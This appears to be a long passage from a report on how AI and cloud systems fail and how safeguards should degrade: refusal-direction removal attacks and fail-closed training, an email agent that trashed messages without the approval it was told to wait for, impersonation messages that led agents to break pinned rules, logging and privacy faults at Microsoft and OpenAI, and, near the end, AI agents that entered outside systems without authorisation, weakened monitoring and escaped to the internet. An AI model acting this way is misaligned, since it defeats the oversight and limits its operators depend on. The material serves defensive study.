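Compaction can't delete what a model learned in training, but learned safeguards can also weaken during long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in ChatGPT in August 2025. It said that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI later began sending some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October 2025, it estimated from its own measurements that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

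*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) is about making learned refusals harder to disable. A model represents some concepts as directions in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can find a direction linked to refusal by comparing the activations for harmful and harmless requests. When Coalson and Hong removed one such direction from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2.5% to 92%. They call this failing open, because losing one internal feature disables the safeguard.

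Their remedy is to train the model to have several mechanisms for refusing, in up to ten rounds. Each round finds a direction the model relies on to refuse, blocks it along with all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse without them. The training also keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

Across five models and six types of attack, the average attack success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. The best competing defence reached 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, but models under that defence answered only 77.6% of harmless requests, compared with 88.5% for models trained with the new method. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions found in training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. When the researchers blocked just the newest direction in each round of training, removing all ten raised the rate to 97%, so the extra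 directions did not independently keep the model from giving harmful answers.

The models had between 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial systems, and none was a reasoning model. One attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against one of them. In a further test that gave attackers more control than the main tests did, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers at least 83.5% of the time.

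Coalson and Hong use "fail-closed" to mean that a model keeps refusing when some of the mechanisms behind refusal fail. If all of them fail, the model answers, whereas a policy engine that fails closed would deny the request. Their method also wouldn't have helped Yue. Trashing old email was wrong only because Yue had asked the agent to wait for approval, and training a model to refuse harmful requests wouldn't prevent an action that isn't harmful in itself.

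### Keeping authority outside the context

Chen proposes "pinning" rules, which means storing them separately and restoring their exact wording after every compaction. In the main tests, this cut violations to zero and used about 47 tokens. The agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, so pinning didn't make them too cautious.

But a pinned rule is still text, and other text can contradict it. When Chen added a message that impersonated the operator and withdrew the rule, agents broke it in 17% of trials. Labelling the pinned rule as one no message could override only reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that the operator's authority needs a separate channel that text in the conversation can't imitate.

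For an action such as deleting email, that channel can be a permission check of the kind Microsoft's toolkit performs. Yue's job could have used three controls that don't depend on the agent's memory:

1. *Permission.* The agent starts with access to read the mailbox but not to change it, which is enough to suggest deletions.
2. *Expiring approval.* If Yue approves a list of 40 messages, the permission service allows the agent to trash those 40 within the next ten minutes. A request to trash a 41st message fails, as does any request after the deadline.
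3. *Reversible deletion.* Approved messages go to the trash, and the agent has no permission to empty it.

Suppose the agent compacts its context five minutes after Yue approves the list and loses its copy. The permission service still has the list, so the worst the agent can do is fail to finish the job. The time limit matters because Yue may change her mind or receive new mail. If the service loses its record of the approval, the agent should return to read-only access.

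OpenClaw already has some of these controls. It stores the rules about which commands need approval in a file on the computer that runs the commands, so compaction can't remove the rules. If nobody answers an approval request in time, OpenClaw denies it. But its documentation also describes a default called "YOLO", in which the agent runs commands without asking. If that default applied to Yue's installation, the sentence she typed was the only approval rule.

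The user can also answer a request with "Always allow", which adds an entry to a list of permitted commands. The request's deadline doesn't apply to this permission. The entry can also be too broad. The documentation's example identifies a program by its location, and the program that searched Yue's mail may also have been able to trash it, so permission to search could also allow deletion. The rules file needs protection too, since an agent with full control of the computer could edit it.

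Yue also needed a way to stop the agent that didn't depend on the conversation. For example, withdrawing the agent's access to her mail account should have worked from her phone even while it ignored her messages.

### Instructions that permissions can't express

Permission systems can handle "delete nothing without approval", but not every instruction is so clear. Yue might have told the agent to keep anything she could need for a tax dispute. Software can recognise a delete command, but it can't reliably tell which messages will matter in a dispute. Wang and colleagues divide restrictions into five types, and permissions suit some much better than others. The examples here are invented:

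| Type | Example | What a permission can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Delete nothing until I approve." | The whole instruction |
| Information | "Don't reveal the merger outside the company." | A block on outside addresses, but not on hints to someone who may pass them on |
| Process | "Check two sources before you answer." | A requirement to open two sources, but not to compare them properly |
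| Preference | "Choose the supplier who treats staff better." | Very little |
| Output | "Keep replies short and friendly." | A word limit, but not a friendly tone |

One response is to enforce a stricter rule than the user asked for. If the agent can't reliably identify the tax messages, it could lose permission to delete any message that has an attachment or comes from an accountant. This rule would keep some useless mail and still fail to protect an important message from a friend.

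The software can also preserve the user's words. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that finds restrictions, stores them separately from the summary, and adds them back after compaction. It kept more than 90% of them in each of three settings, and the models then complied in 93% to 96% of tests. Asking the summariser to preserve restrictions worked less well and kept under 40% in the chat setting. Even with the extractor, a user with ten standing instructions could lose one. If each has a 90% chance of surviving and the losses are independent, all ten survive about 35% of the time.

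Software could treat compaction as a component failure. After each compaction, the agent would only read and draft until the user had confirmed a list of the rules still in force. This is bounded degradation, and it would give the user a chance to notice a missing rule. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, however, the GPT models compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold. Few people would read the same list carefully 28 times, given how quickly Anthropic's testers became careless with permission prompts. At the highest threshold, three of the models averaged between 0.7 and two compactions per run, and a person could reasonably check the list that often.

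If the user also fails to notice that the tax instruction was lost, the agent may trash a message she needs, and she can recover it only if she notices before the trash is emptied. She can't recover an email sent to the wrong person. So when an instruction is too vague to enforce and the action can't be undone, the agent should prepare a draft and let her send it.

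## Services that ran on without records: Microsoft's missing logs

Two faults at Microsoft left services running while some of their records went missing, whereas OpenClaw's compaction can drop an instruction but leaves the full record on disk. In September 2024, several Microsoft cloud services lost part of their security logs for more than two weeks. In July 2025, the researcher Zack Korman found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's files, didn't always record which files it had opened.

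### The stuck uploads of September 2024

A security log records events such as sign-ins and changes to settings. Microsoft collects these records with monitoring agents, which are small conventional programs and not AI agents. Each one stores records on its own machine and uploads them to a central platform. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month* quotes Microsoft's review of the incident, which traces the loss to a repair in the log collection service:

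1. After the repair, the service sometimes told agents to change their upload address several times in quick succession.
2. If an agent was already sending data, its upload processes gradually became stuck waiting for one another.
3. The agent went on collecting records and storing them in a local cache.
4. When the cache filled up, the agent overwrote the oldest records.

Restarting an agent cleared the fault, and the agent then uploaded whatever its cache still held. Nobody could recover the records it had overwritten.

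The fault began at 23:00 UTC on 2 September. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*, Microsoft detected it on 5 September and introduced a partial workaround, periodic restarts, two weeks later. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) gives the dates for each service:

| Service | Incomplete records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Entra (identity and sign-in) | Sign-ins and account activity | 5 September to 3 October |
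| Sentinel (threat detection) | Security alerts | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Monitor | Diagnostic logs | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Healthcare APIs | Diagnostic logs | 7 to 20 September |
| Azure Logic Apps | Platform logs | 8 to 20 September |
| Azure Trusted Signing | Signing logs, so Microsoft undercharged customers | 8 to 27 September |
| Power Platform | Minor errors in reports | 9 to 19 September |
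| Azure Virtual Desktop | Application logs | 14 to 29 September |

The staggered start dates would fit caches that took days to fill. By Mitiga's dates, nearly all the gaps occurred after Microsoft had detected the problem, although Pareekh Jain, a consultant, complained in CSO Online's *Microsoft fails to collect critical security logs, exposing customers to risks* about how long detection took. Restarting the agents on 5 September would probably have saved most of the records, but the engineers may not have known yet that a restart would help.

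Stewart first reported the loss in October, in *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products*. In the customer notice she quotes, Microsoft said the fault hadn't affected the uptime of any service and was unrelated to a security compromise. This assurance about the cause can't establish that no intruder got in during the gap, because a customer would look for signs of one in the missing sign-in records.

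Microsoft's notice, *Multiple Services* (2024), appeared in its administration portal. An index entry dates it to 3 October, four weeks after detection. Only a customer's Global Administrator or a designated "Privacy Reader" could open it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Microsoft vice president John Sheehan said the company had told all affected customers, while security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and heard nothing. The access restriction may explain part of the disagreement, since an administrator could have received the notice without passing it to the security team.

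### Copilot's incomplete audit entries

Microsoft tells customers that the system automatically logs their use of Copilot if auditing is enabled. On 4 July 2025, while testing a product that relied on those logs, Korman found that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. He reports in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that this could happen by chance or a user could cause it deliberately. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files through Copilot without leaving the usual log entry.

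Korman describes the log as empty, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. If an event was still recorded, a customer who only counted events would have seen nothing unusual.

Korman reported the fault at once. Microsoft rated it "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August, but told him on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw, because the fix would reach customers automatically and the flaw wasn't "critical". When Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot after the fix, the audit record named the files. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

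The fix corrected only new log entries. A company that used Copilot before August 2025 may still rely on the older entries in a lawsuit or a privacy investigation, and without a notice from Microsoft it has no particular reason to doubt them.

### Why a missing record goes unnoticed

A missing log entry doesn't stop anyone from working, whereas Google's outage of June 2025 did. An empty log may mean that nothing happened or that the logger has broken, and a security team looking at it can't tell which.

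Another Microsoft product, Defender for Cloud Apps, missed some sign-in events for nine months from 17 February 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft told customers on 16 March 2026, three and a half months after deploying a fix. Entra had kept the same events, so customers could fill the gap if they still had the Entra logs, but an alert about a suspicious sign-in in March 2025 is of little use a year later.

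An accounts agent that is down for a day can pay its suppliers the next day, but a lost sign-in record can't be recovered unless a second copy exists. Missing records also make the surviving ones less informative. If a log loses 30% of sign-ins at random, an intruder who signed in once has a 30% chance of leaving no trace, and one who signed in three times has a 2.7% chance. Microsoft's agents overwrote their oldest records in blocks, so all three sign-ins could have disappeared together.

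Companies can set up alerts for when logs stop arriving. Microsoft's *New Defender for Identity health issue for missing Windows events* (August 2026) announced one for Windows events from a domain controller, a server that manages logins. Such an alert catches a total loss but may miss a partial one. Numbering the records in order would reveal any that go missing after the software writes them, but not events it never recorded.

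To find those, someone has to perform an action and check that the right entry appears. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) did this for a Microsoft tool that companies use to build their own AI agents. In August 2025, four types of administrative change that Microsoft listed as logged produced no record, including switching off an agent's conversation log. Microsoft fixed all four by October, but by mid-November two were again not being logged consistently, and Microsoft's engineers later said they couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software, so it benefits from such findings, but customers can easily repeat its test. The relapse suggests that the test is worth running regularly, and AI laboratories that monitor their own agents need the same kind of test.

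### What the standards allow

NIST covers logging failures in control AU-5 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. According to the text in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, an organisation must alert named people within a time it sets, then take any further action it has chosen, such as overwriting the oldest records, shutting down or ceasing to record. Open Security Architecture adds that an organisation may decide to do nothing beyond the alert. A stricter, optional enhancement, in Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, requires a full or partial shutdown, or a degraded mode with limited functions, unless the organisation has another way to log.

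| Response | What the organisation loses | Does it follow the ordering rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | Records, until someone repairs the log | No |
| Overwrite the oldest records | The start of the story | Only if a safe copy exists elsewhere |
| Stop recording | Everything from then on | No |
| Reduce function | Some actions | Yes, if the system records what it still does |
| Shut down | All actions | Yes |

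FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services, specifies "overwrite oldest record" as a response to audit logging failures, according to Cloudaware's *AU-5 Response to Audit Logging Process Failures (L)(M)(H)*. Microsoft's agents did this when their caches filled up. Overwriting is harmless once the old records have reached central storage, but these agents were overwriting records because they couldn't upload them.

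Windows has a setting that makes the opposite choice. Microsoft's *Audit*, a reference page for the setting, says that when it is on, the computer stops if for any reason it can't log a security event. Tenable's *Audit*, a security company's entry on the same setting, says that it is off by default and that after a halt only administrators can log on until one of them resets it.

The halt has also malfunctioned on Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2. Microsoft found that computers kept running when the disk holding the log was full, because Windows treated a full disk as a different event from a full log. Microsoft also reports that computers in another configuration crashed even though administrators had set them to archive a full log. A company that relies on a halt should therefore test it by filling a log on purpose.

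### Recording an action before taking it

The accounts agent from the earlier examples could follow the ordering rule with a narrower halt, refusing only the actions it can't record. Before paying a supplier $200, for example, it would record the intended payment under a unique number, with the amount, the supplier and the approval. It would wait for confirmation that the log had stored the record, make the payment, and then record the result. Databases use a similar order to recover from crashes.

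| Step that fails | What the agent does | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the intention | Doesn't pay | Nothing, and no money has moved |
| Confirming the record | Doesn't pay; tries again under the same number | Perhaps an intention without a result |
| Making the payment | Records the failure, or asks the bank if the outcome is unclear | An intention, then a failure or an open question |
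| Recording the result | Makes no further payments until it has checked with the bank and updated the log | An intention without a result |

If the agent paid first and recorded afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave the payment unrecorded. Recording first can instead leave an entry for a payment that never happened, but an auditor can identify it by checking the bank statement. The unique number keeps a retry from paying the supplier twice, if the bank also rejects duplicates.

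Confirmation has to come from storage that will keep the record. Microsoft's agents successfully wrote records to their local caches but later overwrote them. Waiting for a central server takes longer, but if each confirmation takes 20 milliseconds, an agent that performs 10,000 actions a day waits only 200 seconds a day.

The Copilot fault shows that a stored record can still omit the important detail. The program that releases a file should write the log entry itself, because it can identify the file without relying on the assistant's report. The entry should also identify the assistant. For a product such as Claude Fable 5, the log of answers should name the model that wrote each one.

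### How long a buffer lasts

If every action needed central confirmation, a busy service would stop whenever the connection dropped, so many systems first store records in a local buffer. Suppose a service writes 1,000 two-kilobyte records a second and has a 10-gigabyte buffer. It produces 2 megabytes of records a second, so during an outage the buffer fills in 10,000 ÷ 2 = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Until then, as the log-software company NXLog points out, an outage delays the records without losing them. After that, the service must stop, switch to read-only work or lose records.

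The choices have different effects in a three-hour outage:

| Choice | Service | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the buffer is full | None for the last 97 minutes | Complete |
| Overwrite the oldest records | Full | The first 97 minutes are missing |
| Discard the newest records | Full | The last 97 minutes are missing |
| Drop to read-only work at 80% full | No changes for the last 113 minutes | Complete |

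If a full log buffer overwrites old records, an intruder can break in and then generate enough harmless activity to erase the evidence. If it discards new records instead, an intruder can fill the buffer before breaking in. Broadcom's *CB Response* describes a security sensor that keeps the old data and drops the new, whereas Microsoft's agents overwrote the old data.

Read-only work still produces records, but usually fewer. If it produces 100 a second, the final 2 gigabytes would take another 167 minutes to fill. The service could then run for nearly four hours in total, instead of 83 minutes, before it had to stop. It would still have to record who reads confidential files, because the Copilot fault involved only reading.

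The buffer also needs time to empty. If central storage accepts 3,000 records a second while the service produces 1,000 new ones, a full buffer of five million records takes about 42 minutes to clear. If a second outage began halfway through, the buffer would fill again in about 42 minutes of normal work. An alert when the buffer is half full gives staff about 42 minutes to restart a stuck upload before they lose any records.

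### Filling the log to stop the service

If a service stops when its log is full, anyone who can fill the log can stop the service. Microsoft warns that an attacker could generate a large volume of events to force a Windows computer to shut down. For this reason, a 2013 security guide for Windows 7, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2013), told administrators to turn this shutdown setting off, and a benchmark reproduced by Tenable gives the same advice. In the buffer example, an attacker who adds 9,000 records a second fills the 10 gigabytes in about eight minutes.

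A per-account quota slows this down. With a limit of 50 records a second, an attacker with one account shortens the 83 minutes only to 79, but an attacker with 100 stolen accounts shortens them to 14. The service must refuse actions beyond the quota, because if it only stopped recording them, an attacker could use up the quota and then act without being recorded.

Separate storage protects the most important records. Suppose payments and permission changes produce ten records a second and have their own gigabyte of storage. It would last almost 14 hours, and a flood of failed logins couldn't use any of it.

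The third reply is to stop only actions that change something. ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* lists a blunter compromise, in which an application shuts down by default "unless availability is an overriding concern". Stopping only changes would keep most of a service available while an attacker flooded the log, but the attacker could still delay a company's payroll. The company would at least notice the delay quickly, unlike a theft that went unrecorded because the log was full.

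These replies justify refusing payments that the agent can't record, but not halting everything. If Entra had refused every sign-in once the caches filled in September 2024, employees at many of Microsoft's customers couldn't have worked. Entra could have suspended changes to administrators' permissions and kept a shorter record of each sign-in. If each record took 100 bytes instead of 2 kilobytes, the buffer in the example would last almost 28 hours, and an investigator would still know who signed in, when and from where.

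## Private data exposed by a fault: ChatGPT in 2023 and Copilot in 2026

A shorter sign-in record also reveals less about people if it leaks. On 20 March 2023, a fault at OpenAI showed some ChatGPT users other people's chat titles and billing details, although nobody had broken in. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails that companies had marked as off limits to it. Both services kept answering, and some answers contained data that a check should have blocked.

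### A reply left on the connection

ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. They reached the cache through a shared pool of connections. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, each connection behaved like two queues, one for requests and one for replies. A server put a request in the first queue, took the next reply from the second, and returned the connection to the pool for reuse.

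Requests and replies stay matched in such a system only if the server collects every reply. A bug in redis-py, the open-source library that managed the connections, allowed them to slip out of step. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request could receive it. Suppose three requests use one connection in turn, and nothing clears it between them:

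| Request | Replies waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's billing details, which the server cancels | Ana's billing details | Ana gets nothing |
| Ben's billing details | Ana's billing details, then Ben's | Ben sees Ana's billing details |
| Carla's chat titles | Ben's billing details, then Carla's titles | Carla gets an error |

Carla gets an error because the software expected a list of titles and received a different type of data. OpenAI reports that most mismatches ended this way. Ben gets no error because the leftover reply is the type of data the software expected.

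At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused a surge in cancelled requests. Some users then saw the titles of another active user's chats, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. The bug may also have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 and 10 a.m. The information included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not the full numbers. It could appear on the subscription management page, and some confirmation emails went to the wrong people. OpenAI believes that very few subscribers' details reached someone else.

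### The check that was missing

The software could reject a reply of the wrong type, but it didn't check that the reply belonged to the user who had made the request. Suppose 1,000 requests receive another user's reply, and 200 of those replies have the right type. Users then get 800 errors and 200 leaks. If the software also checked who owned each reply, they would get 1,000 errors and no leaks. The extra 200 errors are a loss of capability, but under the ordering rule that is preferable to a loss of privacy.

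OpenAI added this check afterwards. It works only if the server identifies the user from a source other than the faulty connection, such as a signed token from the user's browser. If the server read both the user's identity and the billing details from the cache, it might receive Ana's identity and Ana's details in response to Ben's request. The two would match, so the check would pass and Ben would see Ana's details.

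Without the check, OpenAI could not refuse only the wrong replies, so it took all of ChatGPT offline. Paganini (2023), of the news site Security Affairs, reports that users had complained about seeing strangers' chat histories, and that OpenAI discovered the payment leak only when it investigated further. If OpenAI had switched off only the history feature, the subscription pages could have gone on leaking. OpenAI later restored the chat service first and then the history feature, with a few hours of history missing.

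The harmless errors were also a sign of the fault. In the example, four in five mismatches produce an error, so an alert for a sudden rise in replies of the wrong type might have led engineers to the problem soon after 1 a.m. OpenAI has since improved its logging to detect this kind of fault.

### Confidential mail in Copilot's answers

Companies can label an email or document "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that excludes labelled items from Copilot's processing. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some labelled emails anyway. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory of 3 February, which attributes the fault to a "code issue" affecting messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seem to have been unaffected.

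Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, so it had begun by then and perhaps well before, although Fox News dates it from late January. By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix, which it expected to complete by the 24th. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many organisations the fault affected.

Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is plausible, because the messages were in the user's own folders. It makes the Copilot fault much less serious than OpenAI's, which showed people's details to strangers.

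But the DLP policy determines whether an AI system may process a message, while access controls determine which people may read it. Suppose a finance director has a confidential draft about redundancies and asks Copilot to summarise her week for a team newsletter. She is allowed to read the draft, but if Copilot includes a sentence from it in the summary and she doesn't notice, the whole team will read it. The summary may not carry the label that protected the original.

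After receiving Microsoft's fix, Office 365 for IT Pros sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The policy worked, but the reply confirmed that a confidential email about Project Bunny existed, which could cause trouble if the project were a secret merger.

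Running the same test on each mail folder before release would probably have exposed the fault. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that Sent Items is an obvious place to look, since every confidential message a user sends ends up there. A company could also run the test itself daily with an invented project name, much as Datadog tested Copilot Studio's logs.

A safer default might also have helped. The policy allows Copilot to process everything except labelled items, so a message gets through if the code skips the label check. If Copilot could process only messages that the check had cleared, a skipped check would make mail unavailable to Copilot instead of exposing it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a fail-safe default. It wouldn't have helped if the check ran on those two folders and wrongly cleared the messages, and "code issue" could describe either fault.

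Even when everything works, labels can also protect less than users expect. According to Microsoft documentation cited in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026), content that a label excludes from Copilot in certain Office apps can remain available in Copilot Chat. An employee who sees the exclusion work in Word might reasonably assume that it works everywhere. For documents, Office 365 for IT Pros recommends a second control that hides whole SharePoint sites (shared document stores) from Copilot. This control doesn't depend on the labels, so a fault in reading them shouldn't disable it.

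### A device that checks the server first

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) puts the check on the user's own device. PCC handles requests to Apple Intelligence, the company's AI features, that are too demanding for the model on a phone or computer. The server must decrypt a request to answer it, so encryption alone can't keep the contents from the server. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company describes a procedure that makes the server identify its software before it receives anything readable:

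1. The device prepares a request containing the prompt, the choice of model and some settings.
2. A load balancer, which has no information identifying the user, offers the device a small group of servers.
3. Each server supplies an attestation, a signed statement that includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it is running.
4. The device checks the server's certificate and looks for the fingerprint in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but can't remove one without detection.
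5. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.
6. One of them answers, then deletes the user's data.

Suppose an engineer investigating a bug installs a modified version of the software on one server and doesn't enter it in the log. The software's fingerprint doesn't match any in the log, so devices don't give that server the key to any request. If other servers in the group pass the check, users notice nothing. If none pass, the device sends no request and the user loses the feature that needed the cloud, but features that run on the device can keep working. The same happens if a server gives no proof.

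An outage at Apple therefore can't switch the check off. At OpenAI and Microsoft, the company's own servers already held the data when they had to apply the protection, and users couldn't tell whether the servers had applied it.

Apple's servers also have no remote shell, which most operators keep so that engineers can log in and run commands in an emergency. Apple leaves it out even for repairs during a severe outage, arguing that such "break-glass" access is very hard to limit once in use. For example, an administrator who backs up a failing server may accidentally copy users' data. Cloudflare, by contrast, expanded its emergency access after the 2025 outages. Apple can more easily accept a longer outage because a phone can still do other things when its cloud features fail, whereas Cloudflare's customers have their websites go offline.

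### What still rests on trust in Apple

The attestation identifies the software but doesn't prove that the software protects privacy. A version that Apple had properly logged could contain a bug like OpenAI's, and every device would still accept it. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an independent analysis, points out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to forget a request, so deletion depends on the software. Apple limits the damage from such mistakes by regularly recycling the memory that handles user data and by changing the storage encryption keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

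Outsiders can examine that software. Apple gave auditors and selected researchers early access, then opened its tools to everyone, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Researchers can run the server software on a Mac and compare its fingerprint with the log. According to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*, Apple also released the source code of some components, including the filter that keeps user data out of logs, and offered rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws. Cyber Security News reports that one researcher earned $150,000 for finding a flaw that could have redirected data about the model's work to an outside server.

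*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that any assurance about the program's behaviour rests purely on trust. That claim is too strong, because inspection found a flaw and may find others. But researchers can miss flaws, and they may get the software late. Apple promised to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if related updates came out. So for up to three months, a device could send data to software that no outsider had studied. The log would still preserve the software's fingerprint, so Apple couldn't later hide that the version had existed.

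The signatures depend on Apple as well. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, concluded that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A company that controls both the hardware and the keys could, in principle, certify a dishonest server. PCC makes it harder to target a particular person this way, because a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address and the load balancer can't identify who sent a request. An attacker would have to compromise many servers to be reasonably sure of reaching that person, which raises the chance of discovery.

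In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using processors from Intel and NVIDIA and a security chip from Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that components that could leak user data need proof from at least two independent vendors. This reduces dependence on Apple's keys, but a fault at any of the added suppliers may now matter. Apple still approves all the software. It planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so the first requests sent to Google's machines had fewer safeguards than the finished design.

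### When engineers can't read the conversations

Protecting users' data can make other faults harder to fix. In September 2025, Anthropic published a report on three infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that internal controls limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore couldn't examine the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

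One fault affected the step that chooses the next word. A model calculates a probability for every possible word, and software then narrows the choice to the most likely ones. According to notes on the report by a user called snowan, a fast approximate method for narrowing the choice sometimes returned completely wrong results, and Anthropic replaced it with an exact one. A user might have seen one absurd word in an otherwise sensible answer. An engineer who had the complaint but not the answer would have had little evidence of the cause.

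Privacy was one of several obstacles. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an online summary that shares the report's title, adds that each bug produced different symptoms on different kinds of hardware. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to recent changes to its systems. Reading more conversations would have given engineers examples but wouldn't by itself have shown which change was responsible.

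Anthropic also chose these limits itself. Its *Privacy Policy* lists debugging and repairing errors among its purposes for using personal data, which doesn't rule out engineers looking at that data. Keeping the limits followed the ordering rule, because users got worse answers for longer but kept their privacy. Slow repairs do reduce trust in a company, though. During a separate decline in Claude Code in 2026, which Anthropic traced to three other changes, users told the company they felt "gaslit", according to Fortune (2026).

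The records that create a privacy risk are sometimes also needed to limit the harm from a leak. OpenAI combined several data sources to work out whose payment information the cache fault might have exposed, then contacted those people. Apple designed PCC to keep requests separate from users' identities, so if a flaw leaked some requests, Apple probably could not notify the people affected.

### What to record in a degraded mode

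Engineers tend to collect more data when something breaks. Apple warns that a load balancer, for example, can end up logging thousands of users' requests in full during a troubleshooting session. Such logging breaks the first condition of the ordering rule if the system would not normally allow it, because the fault has then created a new power to read private data. The operator should therefore decide in advance what a degraded system may record. For a service like ChatGPT, the list might look like this:

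| Information | Use during a fault | Way to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time, server, software version and error code | Connects errors with a recent change | Fixed fields with no free text |
| Whether the reply belonged to the requester | Reveals leaks between users | Record yes or no, not the reply |
| The account involved | Allows the company to notify people | Replace the account number with a code |
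| The conversation | Helps engineers reproduce the bug | Use only what the user submits, and delete it after a set time |

Fixed fields are safer than a filter that removes private details from ordinary text, because the filter can fail too. The context snapshots in the error log of Microsoft's policy engine can hold a bank account number, while an error code has no room for one. PCC takes the stricter approach and lets a log leave a server only if Apple has specified and reviewed the log's structure in advance.

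If the company replaces account numbers with codes by running them through a public scrambling function (a hash), anyone who obtains the log can hash every possible number and compare the results. At ten million hashes a second, checking 100 million account numbers takes ten seconds. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the company stores the key away from the log. Staff could then reserve the key for when they have to notify people.

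Engineers can do much of the diagnosis with totals. If users normally rate 2% of answers as bad, 10,000 ratings of answers from one type of hardware should include about 200 bad ones, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 30 or so. If the count reaches 300 on one type and stays near 200 on the others, engineers can tell which hardware to investigate without opening any conversations. Tagging each rating with the software version would also have helped Anthropic connect the complaints of late August with a particular change. Totals for very small groups still need protection, because a total for a customer with one employee describes that employee.

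An operator can also send its own test questions to every type of server and compare the answers, which involves no user data. If a fault spoils one answer in 1,000 at random, 3,000 test questions have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. But real faults are less predictable. According to snowan's notes, the word-choice bug behaved inconsistently, and a bug that appears only in long conversations won't show up in short tests.

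Engineers may then need to read real conversations, and a user who received the bad answer can choose to submit theirs. The submit button should show exactly what it will send, because a user reporting one absurd word may have pasted a medical letter earlier in the same chat.

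## Stopping AI development when safeguards fail: laboratories and governments in 2026

Apple's devices send nothing to a server that can't prove which software it is running. An AI laboratory could similarly refuse to start a training run until it has shown that the run's safeguards work. Under the ordering rule, a laboratory whose monitoring or containment proves inadequate should cut back its training runs, tests and releases until it has fixed the problem, instead of continuing them with less oversight.

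According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI's agents also weakened some of the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour. Both companies stopped part of their work, although Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause only months earlier.

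### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two reasons for the company's first pause. One was the July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have "Critical" hacking ability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required safeguards for Critical systems during development as well as before release.

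The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Much of the work OpenAI stopped was reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

| | After the July breach | From 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools; RL on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models |
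| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Tests in which AI agents attacked OpenAI's containment |
| What allowed work to resume | Stronger isolation, network controls and monitoring | Repairs to the flaws those tests found, and training without internet access |
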